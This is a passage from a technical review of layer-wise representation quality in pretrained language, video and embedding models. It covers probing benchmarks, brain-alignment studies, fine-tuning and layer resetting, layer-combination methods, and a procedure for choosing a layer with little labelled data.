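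The best layer can also depend on how the user obtains the vector. *ReverseEOL* (2026) extracts text vectors from ordinary language models with a prompt, typically one that asks for the sentence's meaning in a single word. In Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models of about 7 billion parameters, the last layer was never the best for judging sentence similarity, but the layer just below it was the best or very close. This is likely because the prompt makes the next word a summary of the sentence, so the pretraining task overlaps with the user's task and layers near the output become useful for both.

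### LAYERSCOPE

Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (*LAYERSCOPE*, 2026) extended the question to video, using seven frozen models with very different designs. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for each video clip, then trained a linear probe on eight examples per class or clustered the clips without labels. The Breakfast dataset shows people preparing food, and UCF101 shows 101 kinds of human action. Each cell below gives the best layer's score, with that layer's number in parentheses, followed by the final layer's score. Scores are averaged over ten runs and multiplied by 100.

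| Model | Trained to | Layers | Breakfast classification | UCF101 classification | UCF101 clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | predict masked parts of a video | 24 | 33.25 (22) → 31.10 | 81.29 (23) → 80.72 | 77.07 (23) → 77.02 |
| PE-AV Small | match video, audio and text | 4 | 51.85 (4) → 51.85 | 93.38 (1) → 92.48 | 82.83 (1) → 75.89 |
| PE-AV Large | match video, audio and text | 4 | 52.95 (2) → 52.00 | 92.75 (1) → 89.60 | 90.75 (1) → 88.06 |
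| X-CLIP | match video and text | 12 | 12.03 (12) → 12.03 | 83.59 (12) → 83.59 | 80.51 (10) → 79.60 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | generate text | 42 | 12.63 (15) → 10.57 | 80.17 (14) → 70.76 | 76.65 (13) → 59.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | produce embeddings | 28 | 46.46 (28) → 46.46 | 94.13 (28) → 94.13 | 92.58 (28) → 92.58 |
| LCO-Embedding-Omni-3B | produce embeddings | 36 | 43.27 (36) → 43.27 | 92.68 (34) → 92.38 | 91.41 (35) → 90.79 |

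An intermediate layer is best in 14 of these 21 comparisons. It is also best for five of the seven models on another classification dataset, HMDB51, bringing the total to 19 of 28. Every model except Qwen3-VL does best at an intermediate layer in at least one comparison, matching the six models that Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues report. But in eight of the 19 cases the gain is smaller than one point. V-JEPA 2 gains only 0.06 on clustering, and its score at that layer has a standard deviation of 0.40 between runs.

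Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also give the wrong count for how often the best layer beat the model's default output, which may include extra pooling or projection steps. They report 100 cases across 21 comparisons, but their table shows 11.

Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and LCO are all autoregressive, but their performance varies across layers in very different ways. Gemma 4 peaks about a third of the way up, and its clustering score falls almost 17 points by the last layer. Qwen3-VL and LCO, which were trained specifically to produce embeddings, do best at or near the last layer. This suggests that what a model is finally trained to do matters more than whether it is autoregressive. The PE-AV models are not autoregressive and usually do best at layer 1 or 2 of 4, which also suggests that performance can decline by the top layer without autoregression. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues warn that the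 models also differ in data, architecture and output processing, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

The best layer also varies among models trained to produce embeddings. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) varied the layer that supplied the local vectors used for matching, but always took the summary vector from the last layer. On document images, jina-embeddings-v4 did best with its last layer, by more than 2.5 points. Of two Qwen3-VL embedding models, one did best with layer 20 of 28 and the other with layer 28 of 36. Over a wider set of 24 tasks, the choice made almost no difference for the smaller Qwen model, which scored 80.16 with layer 20 and 80.10 with its last layer.

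On a different kind of task, finding a video from a written description, the best layers in *LAYERSCOPE* were nearly always at or near the top. The method may partly explain this. To make text and video comparable at every layer, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues passed each layer's vectors through the model's own output steps, which had been trained on the top layer's output, rather than training a separate projection for each layer. As with the logit lens, this can make lower layers look worse than they are.

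They also tried choosing a layer without labels. The best of their geometric measures was RankMe, which estimates how many directions the vectors of a whole dataset spread across. On average, the layer with the highest RankMe scored 1.43 points below the best layer, while the last layer scored 2.49 points below it. RankMe did badly enough in some cases, including Gemma 4 on UCF101, that it can't replace testing the layers on the task itself.

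### Both halves of the trade-off

These benchmarks test only half of Liu and colleagues' claim, because they measure how useful each layer's vectors are but not how well each layer predicts words. A trade-off between the two would produce a low MTEB score at the last layer, but so would any other change near the output that makes a text's meaning harder to read from the vectors.

Some of the missing data comes from research on the human brain. Neuroscientists use language models to predict brain activity, and a dispute about why this works has led several groups to measure word prediction as well. Usually, volunteers listen to a story in a scanner, and a model processes the transcript. Researchers then fit a linear probe, in this case a regression from one layer's vectors to the activity at each point in the brain, and test it on a story that wasn't used for fitting. The brain score is the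 correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, proposed that language models fit brain activity because their features are useful for many purposes, rather than because the brain also works by predicting upcoming words, a theory called predictive coding. They scanned five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, and compared 97 sets of vectors from language models, translation systems, taggers and older word-vector methods.

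Across the 97 sets, the brain score had a correlation of 0.847 with the ability to predict the next word and 0.864 with general transfer, which Antonello and Huth measured by how well a 20-number summary of one set's information could predict the other sets. The first correlation seems to support predictive coding, but the second is slightly higher. The brain score also had a correlation of 0.780 with how well a set predicted the vectors of an English-to-German translation system, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. A high correlation of this kind therefore cannot show what the brain is trying to do.

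Comparing the layers of a single model separates the two explanations better. In two sizes of GPT-2, next-word prediction improved almost steadily up to the last layers, whereas the brain score peaked 60% to 80% of the way up and then fell steeply. To check whether the last layer still contained information about the brain that earlier layers lacked, Antonello and Huth fitted regressions on layer 9 of the smaller model, on layer 12, its last, and on both together. Layer 12 explained no significant variation beyond what layer 9 explained, but layer 9 explained some that layer 12 did not.

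This matches the training experiments, where prediction and transfer also rose together across models but not across the layers of one model.

The other side of the dispute relies on information about future words. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analysed scans of 304 people listening to short stories, and found that models fitted brain activity better when supplemented with predictions over several timescales. Antonello and Huth reply that such information could improve the fit by accident, because features that serve one linguistic purpose often serve others. A later commentary, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026), discusses evidence that the statistics of language could produce this effect without any prediction by the brain. Neighbouring words are correlated, so the vector of a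 future word also contains information about words the listener has already heard. Antonello and Huth claim only to have shown that this kind of evidence doesn't support predictive coding, not that they have refuted it.

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) measured word prediction and the brain score at every layer of six left-to-right transformers with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Word prediction, measured with the tuned lens, improved at every layer through the last, while the brain score peaked 40% to 70% of the way up. Liu and colleagues described the same pattern in much smaller models, using a very different test of generality.

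Across the layers of all six models, however, better word prediction went with a better fit to fMRI scans, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between surprisal and the brain score. The two mostly improve together up to the peak layer and diverge only above it.

Intrinsic dimension correlated more strongly with the fMRI scores, at 0.88. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello interpret high dimension as a sign that a layer has built up abstract features. To check whether high dimension was enough without learned features, they tested random features of high dimension, which reached a brain score of only about 0.04, while the best layers of trained models exceeded 0.1. High dimension is therefore more likely to be a by-product of useful features than the reason they fit the brain.

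A good brain score is only indirect evidence of general features. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) offers some support for linking the two. It used a sparse autoencoder that orders a model's features from widely applicable to narrow, and found that predictions of activity in the brain's language areas depended mostly on the widely applicable ones.

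The advantage of middle layers is common but not universal. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found this advantage in both left-to-right models and BERT-type encoders, which again counts against autoregression as the sole cause. In contrast, brain scores rose through to the last layer in the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper, and in one study of video models they declined from the early layers onwards.

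The position of the peak also depends on the recording method. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* used electrodes over a language area in the frontal lobe and reports a peak at layer 22 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used magnetic recordings from outside the head and found the best fit at layer 7 of the same model and at layer 3 of Llama 2.

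Some of this variation may come from signals that have little to do with language. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) notes that brain scores can depend strongly on how fast the words come, where they fall in the story, and whether researchers shuffle the data before dividing it into training and test sets. Such signals may be easier to read from some layers than from others, so they could change which layer scores highest as well as raise the scores.

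## Fine-tuning, resetting and choosing layers

The layer-by-layer benchmarks kept each encoder frozen, but many users fine-tune it on their own task. A top layer that gives poor vectors when frozen may still be easy to adapt. If top layers are too specialised for pretraining, they should need the most adaptation, and in an extreme case a user would do better to discard those layers' pretrained weights.

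### Gradual unfreezing

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, had already designed a training method around this idea a year before Liu and colleagues' experiment. Their encoder was a three-layer LSTM pretrained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. They first continued its language-model training on text from the user's task, then added a new classifier and trained it by gradual unfreezing:

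1. Freeze every layer except the last, and train for one epoch (one pass through the labelled data).
2. Unfreeze the next layer down and train all the unfrozen layers for another epoch.
3. Continue downwards until every layer is trainable, then train until performance stops improving.

The aim is to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a small labelled set overwrites what the network learned in pretraining. Howard and Ruder started from the top because Yosinski and colleagues had found that the last layers of image networks were the least general. Liu and colleagues thought their ELMo results supported the same order, since the first contextual layer already transfers well and may gain nothing from fine-tuning.

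Howard and Ruder's own tests only weakly support gradual unfreezing. The table shows validation error in per cent for film reviews (IMDb), question types (TREC-6) and news topics (AG).

| How the classifier and encoder were trained | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without pretraining | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| All layers at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
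| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| All layers at once, smaller steps in lower layers | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing, smaller steps in lower layers | 5.39 | 5.86 | 6.04 |
| The same, with a changing learning rate | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Gradual unfreezing by itself lowered the error on film reviews by half a point and made no difference on the other two datasets. Howard and Ruder got a larger improvement by giving each layer a learning rate 2.6 times smaller than that of the layer above. Adding gradual unfreezing to this technique lowered the error on two datasets and raised it on the third. The best recipe also raises the learning rate briefly and then lowers it slowly. The comparison doesn't include a run that combines this schedule with the per-layer rates but omits unfreezing, so it is unclear how much unfreezing contributed to the best result.

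On two of the three datasets, training only the last layer did worse than training from scratch. The lower layers evidently had to change too, even if their features were general.

Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, tried gradual unfreezing on ELMo. For named entity recognition, the average F1 on development data over five runs was 95.1 when they trained all layers at once and 95.5 with gradual unfreezing. Liu and colleagues expected a gain, but it has another possible explanation. A new classifier starts with random weights, so its first error signals are poor, and freezing the lower layers protects them from those signals whether or not the top layers are specialised.

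### Which layers fine-tuning changes

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, measured the changes directly in BERT-base. They fine-tuned it separately on MNLI (textual entailment), SQuAD (question answering) and parsing, then compared each layer before and after. For 5,000 tokens, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors in the original layer and again in the fine-tuned one. The score for layer $j$ is the correlation between the two sets of similarities:

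$$r_j = \mathrm{corr}_{a<b}\big(\cos(h_{a,j},h_{b,j}),\ \cos(h'_{a,j},h'_{b,j})\big)$$

Here $h_{a,j}$ is the original vector of token $a$, and $h'_{a,j}$ is its vector after fine-tuning. A score of 1 means the arrangement of the token vectors relative to each other is unchanged, even if they have all rotated together.

In every case the layers nearest the input changed very little and the top layers changed most. How far down the changes reached depended on the task. After training on MNLI, the second-highest layer still had a score of 0.84. Training on SQuAD changed the layers up to 7 only slightly and those above sharply. Training on parsing changed the network from layer 4 or 5 upwards.

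Merchant and colleagues then froze the lower layers during fine-tuning to see how many layers needed to change. On MNLI, performance did not drop much unless they froze the last two layers as well. On SQuAD, it dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change, and on parsing it dropped with even fewer layers frozen.

These results fit the view that top layers are too specialised, but Merchant and colleagues point out that the training signal weakens as it passes down from the output. The top layers would therefore change most even if they were no more specialised than the others. The parsing result also fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' reasoning. BERT's middle layers already do well on grammatical probes, so they should have needed little adjustment for a grammatical task, yet parsing required the deepest changes of the three tasks.

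Fine-tuning also left most linguistic information in place. Part-of-speech F1, originally 97.53, fell by 0.17 points after training on MNLI and by 1.52 after SQuAD. The score for labelling phrases rose by 4.35 points after training on parsing. Even the top layers keep much of their original form. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) applied classifiers trained on the original BERT's vectors, unchanged, to the vectors of a BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging. At layer 11 they still scored 0.735, a drop of 0.100. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) likewise describes the changes to the higher layers as slight. Those layers were presumably useful for more than pretraining, since fine-tuning did not have to rebuild them.

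### Resetting layers to random values

A more drastic test replaces pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) reset every layer of BERT-base above layer $k$ in this way, for each $k$ from 0 to 12, and then fine-tuned the whole network. The architecture stays the same, and residual connections let the network learn to bypass a reset layer that does not help. The tasks were classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and deciding whether a passage answers a question. The researchers fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples, but the grammar dataset was too small for the largest size.

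With more fine-tuning data, more of the benefit of pretraining came from the early layers. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn substitutes for the pretrained middle and upper layers from a large dataset, but still depends on those layers when the dataset is small. They also reset or preserved blocks of three layers, using 5,000 examples. The early blocks were generally the most useful, but resetting middle layers did the most harm on the sentiment task, and the question-answering task depended almost entirely on the first four layers. Resetting any single layer made little difference, except for layer 1 on the grammar task.

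The layers that mattered in fine-tuning often did not have the best probing scores. Frozen probes scored near chance on all three tasks in the first six layers, yet keeping only those layers' weights improved fine-tuning greatly. Part of this mismatch may come from the probes, which Tamkin and colleagues trained with the same very small learning rate as fine-tuning. But the two measures can also differ because a probe tests the vectors a layer produces, while fine-tuning starts from the layer's weights. An early layer may do useful processing long before the answer is linearly readable. The two measures agreed better with 500 examples, as expected if a small dataset hardly changes the network.

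These experiments show that the upper layers are easier to replace than the lower ones when data is plentiful, but not that the upper layers do harm. To show harm, random weights would have to beat the pretrained ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in the 24-layer BERT-large, in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*. They reset the pooler, a small extra layer that prepares a summary vector for classification, and between one and six of the top layers, choosing the number on validation data. The table gives average test scores over 20 random seeds, first for the usual three epochs and then for longer training.

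| Dataset | 3 epochs, pretrained → reset | Longer, pretrained → reset |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 69.5 → 72.6 | 72.3 → 73.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase), 1,000 examples | 80.5 → 84.6 | 83.8 → 86.0 |
| STS-B (similarity), 1,000 examples | 84.7 → 87.2 | 88.0 → 88.4 |
| CoLA (grammar), 1,000 examples | 45.9 → 47.6 | 48.8 → 48.4 |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?), 1,000 examples | 78.6 → 81.9 | 81.4 → 82.1 |
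| MNLI (entailment), 1,000 examples | 52.2 → 66.4 | 67.5 → 68.8 |

With three epochs, resetting raised the average score on all twelve datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested, including these six. This is the best evidence from fine-tuning that top layers are too specialised, and it agrees with BERT-large's probing scores, which fall mostly after layer 20. But with longer training, the average gain from resetting across the six rows of the table falls from 4.8 points to 0.8, and on CoLA it turns into a small loss. Three epochs on 1,000 examples are only 96 updates. The pretrained top layers are a poor starting point for such a short training run, but longer training overcomes most of this disadvantage.

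Resetting too many layers also made results level off or get worse, and on some datasets resetting the pooler alone helped. Zhang and colleagues say only that the top layers are "potentially overspecialized", and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

Zhang and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with those of Tamkin and colleagues, who found that BERT relies more on its upper layers when the fine-tuning dataset is small. But Tamkin and colleagues used BERT-base, whose probing scores decline only mildly at the top, while Zhang and colleagues used BERT-large, whose scores drop steeply. Zhang and colleagues also reset at most the top quarter of the network, so both results could be right. Settling the question would require the same resets in both sizes of BERT, with the same number of updates.

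### One layer or a scalar mix

With a frozen encoder, the simplest way to avoid choosing a layer is to use the scalar mix, a learned weighted average of all layers. Liu and colleagues' appendix gives its score on every task. The table compares the scalar mix with the best single layer on grandparent labels, with that layer's number in parentheses, and counts on how many of the 21 measures the scalar mix does better.

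| Encoder | Best single layer | Scalar mix | Wins for the mix, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer ELMo LSTM | 81.61 (1) | 81.56 | 7 |
| 4-layer ELMo LSTM | 81.57 (1) | 81.36 | 7 |
| 6-layer ELMo transformer | 82.16 (3) | 83.38 | 15 |
| OpenAI transformer | 72.66 (8) | 73.11 | 19 |
| BERT-base | 81.04 (8) | 81.67 | 14 |
| BERT-large | 82.78 (16) | 83.51 | 14 |

The mix of layers does no better than layer 1 in the LSTMs but usually beats the best single layer in the transformers. Comparing it with the best layer understates its practical advantage, because a user would not know in advance which layer scores best. The mix scores more than 11 points higher than BERT-large's top layer.

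Recurrence only partly explains the LSTMs' results. In all eleven LSTMs that Liu and colleagues trained on labelling tasks, the mix had a higher average transfer score than any single layer. For example, with conjuncts as the training task, the mix scored 56.92 and the best layer scored 50.24. A mix helps when the layers contain different useful information, and in ELMo the first contextual layer seems to contain most of what these linear probes can use.

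The mix can also score well below a single layer. On conjuncts, the 4-layer LSTM scores 36.37 with layer 1 and 28.42 with the mix. BERT-large scores 90.13 on the function of prepositions with layer 16 and 87.06 with the mix, although that gap is only 14 of the 456 test prepositions. In principle, a scalar mix can imitate any single layer by giving it nearly all the weight, so the lower scores must come from training the weights imperfectly or overfitting them.

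### Newer ways of combining frozen layers

Some widely used tools, such as BERTScore, fix a layer in advance. BERTScore rates a generated sentence by comparing its word vectors with those of a human-written reference. For each encoder, its developers picked the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations. This works because BERTScore always does the same job, but the chosen layer may not suit a different one.

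Two methods from 2026 combine layers separately for each task. The one by Batra and colleagues picks three or four layers, using 20% of the training data. It first fits a simple linear regression from each layer to the labels and chooses a layer that fits well and whose variance is evenly spread. It then removes from every other layer whatever the chosen layers $S$ already express:

$$\tilde{X}_j = X_j - X_S\,(X_S^{\top}X_S + \varepsilon I)^{-1}X_S^{\top}X_j$$

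Each row of $X_j$ is one example's vector at layer $j$, $X_S$ contains the chosen layers' vectors side by side, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. The choice of the next layer depends mainly on how well the remainder $\tilde{X}_j$ predicts the errors left by the layers chosen so far, so a layer that repeats an earlier choice gets a low score. Finally, a linear classifier takes the chosen layers' concatenated vectors as input.

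On seven text classification datasets, using four selected layers instead of only the last layer raised average accuracy from 54.25% to 64.89% in ModernBERT and from 67.55% to 73.33% in BERT-large. Joining the last four layers gave 56.27% in ModernBERT and 70.11% in BERT-large, so the improvement doesn't come just from giving the classifier a larger input. But careful selection may matter less than drawing on different depths. On one dataset, ModernBERT scored 78.07% with the last layer, 93.88% with four random layers and 94.48% with the four selected layers. On another, the scores were 62.84%, 77.47% and 78.51%.

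Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, use every layer of a frozen language model. They average each layer's word vectors into one vector and treat the resulting vectors as the nodes of a fixed graph in which each node has four neighbours. A small trained network repeatedly updates each node from its neighbours, then pools the nodes into a single vector for the classifier.

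Across five classification tasks and four models, from Pythia-410M to two models with 8 billion parameters, accuracy was on average 33 points higher than with the last layer and 25 points higher than with the best single layer. Most of that gain does not require combining layers, however. The averages over all 20 combinations of model and task, computed from their results, are:

| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy |
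|---|---|
| Last layer | 55.2% |
| Learned weighted sum of all layers | 56.0% |
| Best single layer | 62.7% |
| Last layer, through a trained non-linear network | 79.8% |
| All layers, through Ulanovski and colleagues' method | 87.9% |

A non-linear network trained on the last layer alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, and combining layers adds a substantial 8 points more. The best single layer might also have done much better with a non-linear network on top, so the 25-point lead overstates the value of combining layers.

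The learned weighted sum, which resembles ELMo's scalar mix, did worse than the best single layer in all 20 cases. This may be because vector lengths in large left-to-right models differ greatly between layers, which lets a few layers dominate the sum. The mix's good results in BERT do not necessarily extend to newer models.

The method also transferred poorly to biomedical text. Ulanovski and colleagues trained it on general sentence pairs, then tested it without further training on BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentence pairs. The best single layer scored higher than the method in all four models, with 74.80 against 56.59 in Pythia-410M. A combination with more trained weights can overfit its training text.

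### Choosing a layer with a small labelled set

Suppose a user has a frozen 24-layer transformer and 1,000 labelled reviews. The results so far suggest this procedure:

1. Set aside 200 reviews for a final test. Divide the other 800 into five parts, train on four and validate on the fifth, and rotate until every part has served for validation.
2. Choose a few candidates before seeing any scores, such as layers 6, 10, 14, 18 and 24. For an LSTM with two to four layers, try them all. For a model trained to produce embeddings, include the layers just below the top.
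3. Train the classifier that will go into use on each candidate, and tune its settings separately for each layer.
4. Compare the candidates on the same reviews. If the leaders are too close to separate, take a default fixed in advance, such as layer 14, which is roughly 60% of the way up.
5. Score the chosen layer once on the 200 test reviews.

Step 3 matters because probes trained too briefly can rank the layers wrongly. Batra and colleagues also tried picking the four ModernBERT layers with the best individual probes. On one dataset, the four layers chosen after five epochs of probe training scored 94.55%, but the four chosen after one epoch scored 91.06%, which was lower than the score for four randomly chosen layers.

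The reason for limiting the candidates is that the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If $m$ layers are equally good, with true accuracy $p$, and a user validates them on $n$ examples, the winner's score exceeds $p$ on average by about

$$c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the layers' errors, and $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent standard normal variables, about 1.16 for five layers and 1.95 for 24. With an accuracy of 80%, a correlation of 0.75 and a single validation set of 200 reviews, the best of 24 identical layers would appear 2.8 points better than it is. That is as large as some of the real gains from middle layers. Five candidates reduce the excess to 1.6 points, and validating on all 800 reviews reduces it further, to about 0.8.

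Comparing two layers review by review is more precise than comparing their accuracies. Suppose layer 14 is right on 60 reviews that layer 24 gets wrong, and layer 24 is right on 36 that layer 14 gets wrong. Layer 14 then leads by 24 reviews out of 800, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is about $\sqrt{60+36}/800$, or 1.2 points, so the lead is probably real. If the counts were 30 and 24, the lead would be 0.75 points with a standard error of 0.9, and the user should keep the default.

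Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting when choosing between fine-tuned models. They trained BERT-large with 50 random seeds and simulated a user who keeps the run with the best validation score. Validation scores improved with more runs, but test scores eventually got worse. They recommend trying five or ten runs.

If several layers of a transformer do about equally well, a scalar mix is also worth trying, preferably after rescaling the layers' vectors to similar lengths. More elaborate combinations need more labels. With Pythia-410M, Ulanovski and colleagues' method beat the best single layer with 8 or more examples per class on three tasks, but needed 32 per class on emotion.

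### When to fine-tune instead

In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters and colleagues compared fine-tuning an encoder with freezing it and feeding a scalar mix of its layers to a larger task-specific network. Each cell gives the frozen score, then the fine-tuned one.

| Task | ELMo | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 91.7 → 91.9 | 92.2 → 92.4 |
| Sentiment | 91.8 → 91.2 | 93.0 → 93.5 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 79.6 → 76.4 | 84.6 → 84.6 |
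| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 76.0 → 74.7 | 78.1 → 84.8 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 75.9 → 75.5 | 82.9 → 87.1 |

The choice between freezing and fine-tuning the encoder made little difference for labelling words or classifying single sentences. On tasks with pairs of sentences, ELMo did better frozen, while BERT gained up to 6.7 points from fine-tuning. Peters and colleagues attribute this mainly to pretraining, since BERT was trained to judge whether one passage follows another and ELMo saw only single sentences. Architecture may also contribute, because attention can directly relate words in one sentence to words in the other.

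A frozen encoder often needs a capable network on top. On the development data for named entity recognition, frozen ELMo scored 91.9 with a simple output layer and 95.5 with an added bidirectional LSTM. Adding the same LSTM to a fine-tuned ELMo lowered its score from 95.5 to 95.2. Fine-tuning therefore helps more when the classifier on top is simple.

Lighter forms of fine-tuning do not always beat a good combination of frozen layers. Ulanovski and colleagues compared their encoders with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. At least one of their encoders beat LoRA in 13 of 15 classification comparisons. LoRA won the other two by a wide margin, scoring 91.98% against 73.43% on the emotion task with Llama 3 8B. But LoRA's results were erratic. With Gemma 2 2B, it scored 56.77% on one task where the frozen last layer scored 62.16%, so better tuning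 might have changed several of the comparisons.

With a small dataset, the training details can matter more than the choice of layer. The optimizer that many BERT users adopted omits a correction for its first steps. When Zhang and colleagues used it to fine-tune on RTE, 48% of their runs ended below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. Restoring the correction and training longer are the first things to try, and resetting the top few layers is a reasonable next experiment if training time is short.

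The frozen model is also worth keeping for comparison. When Batra and colleagues fine-tuned the image model DINOv2 with a classifier on its last layer, accuracy at recognising cars rose from 49.4% to 76.8%, but accuracy at recognising scenes fell from 68.5% to 66.4%. Combining three layers of the frozen model gave 72.0% on scenes, better than fine-tuning with either the last layer or the three-layer combination.
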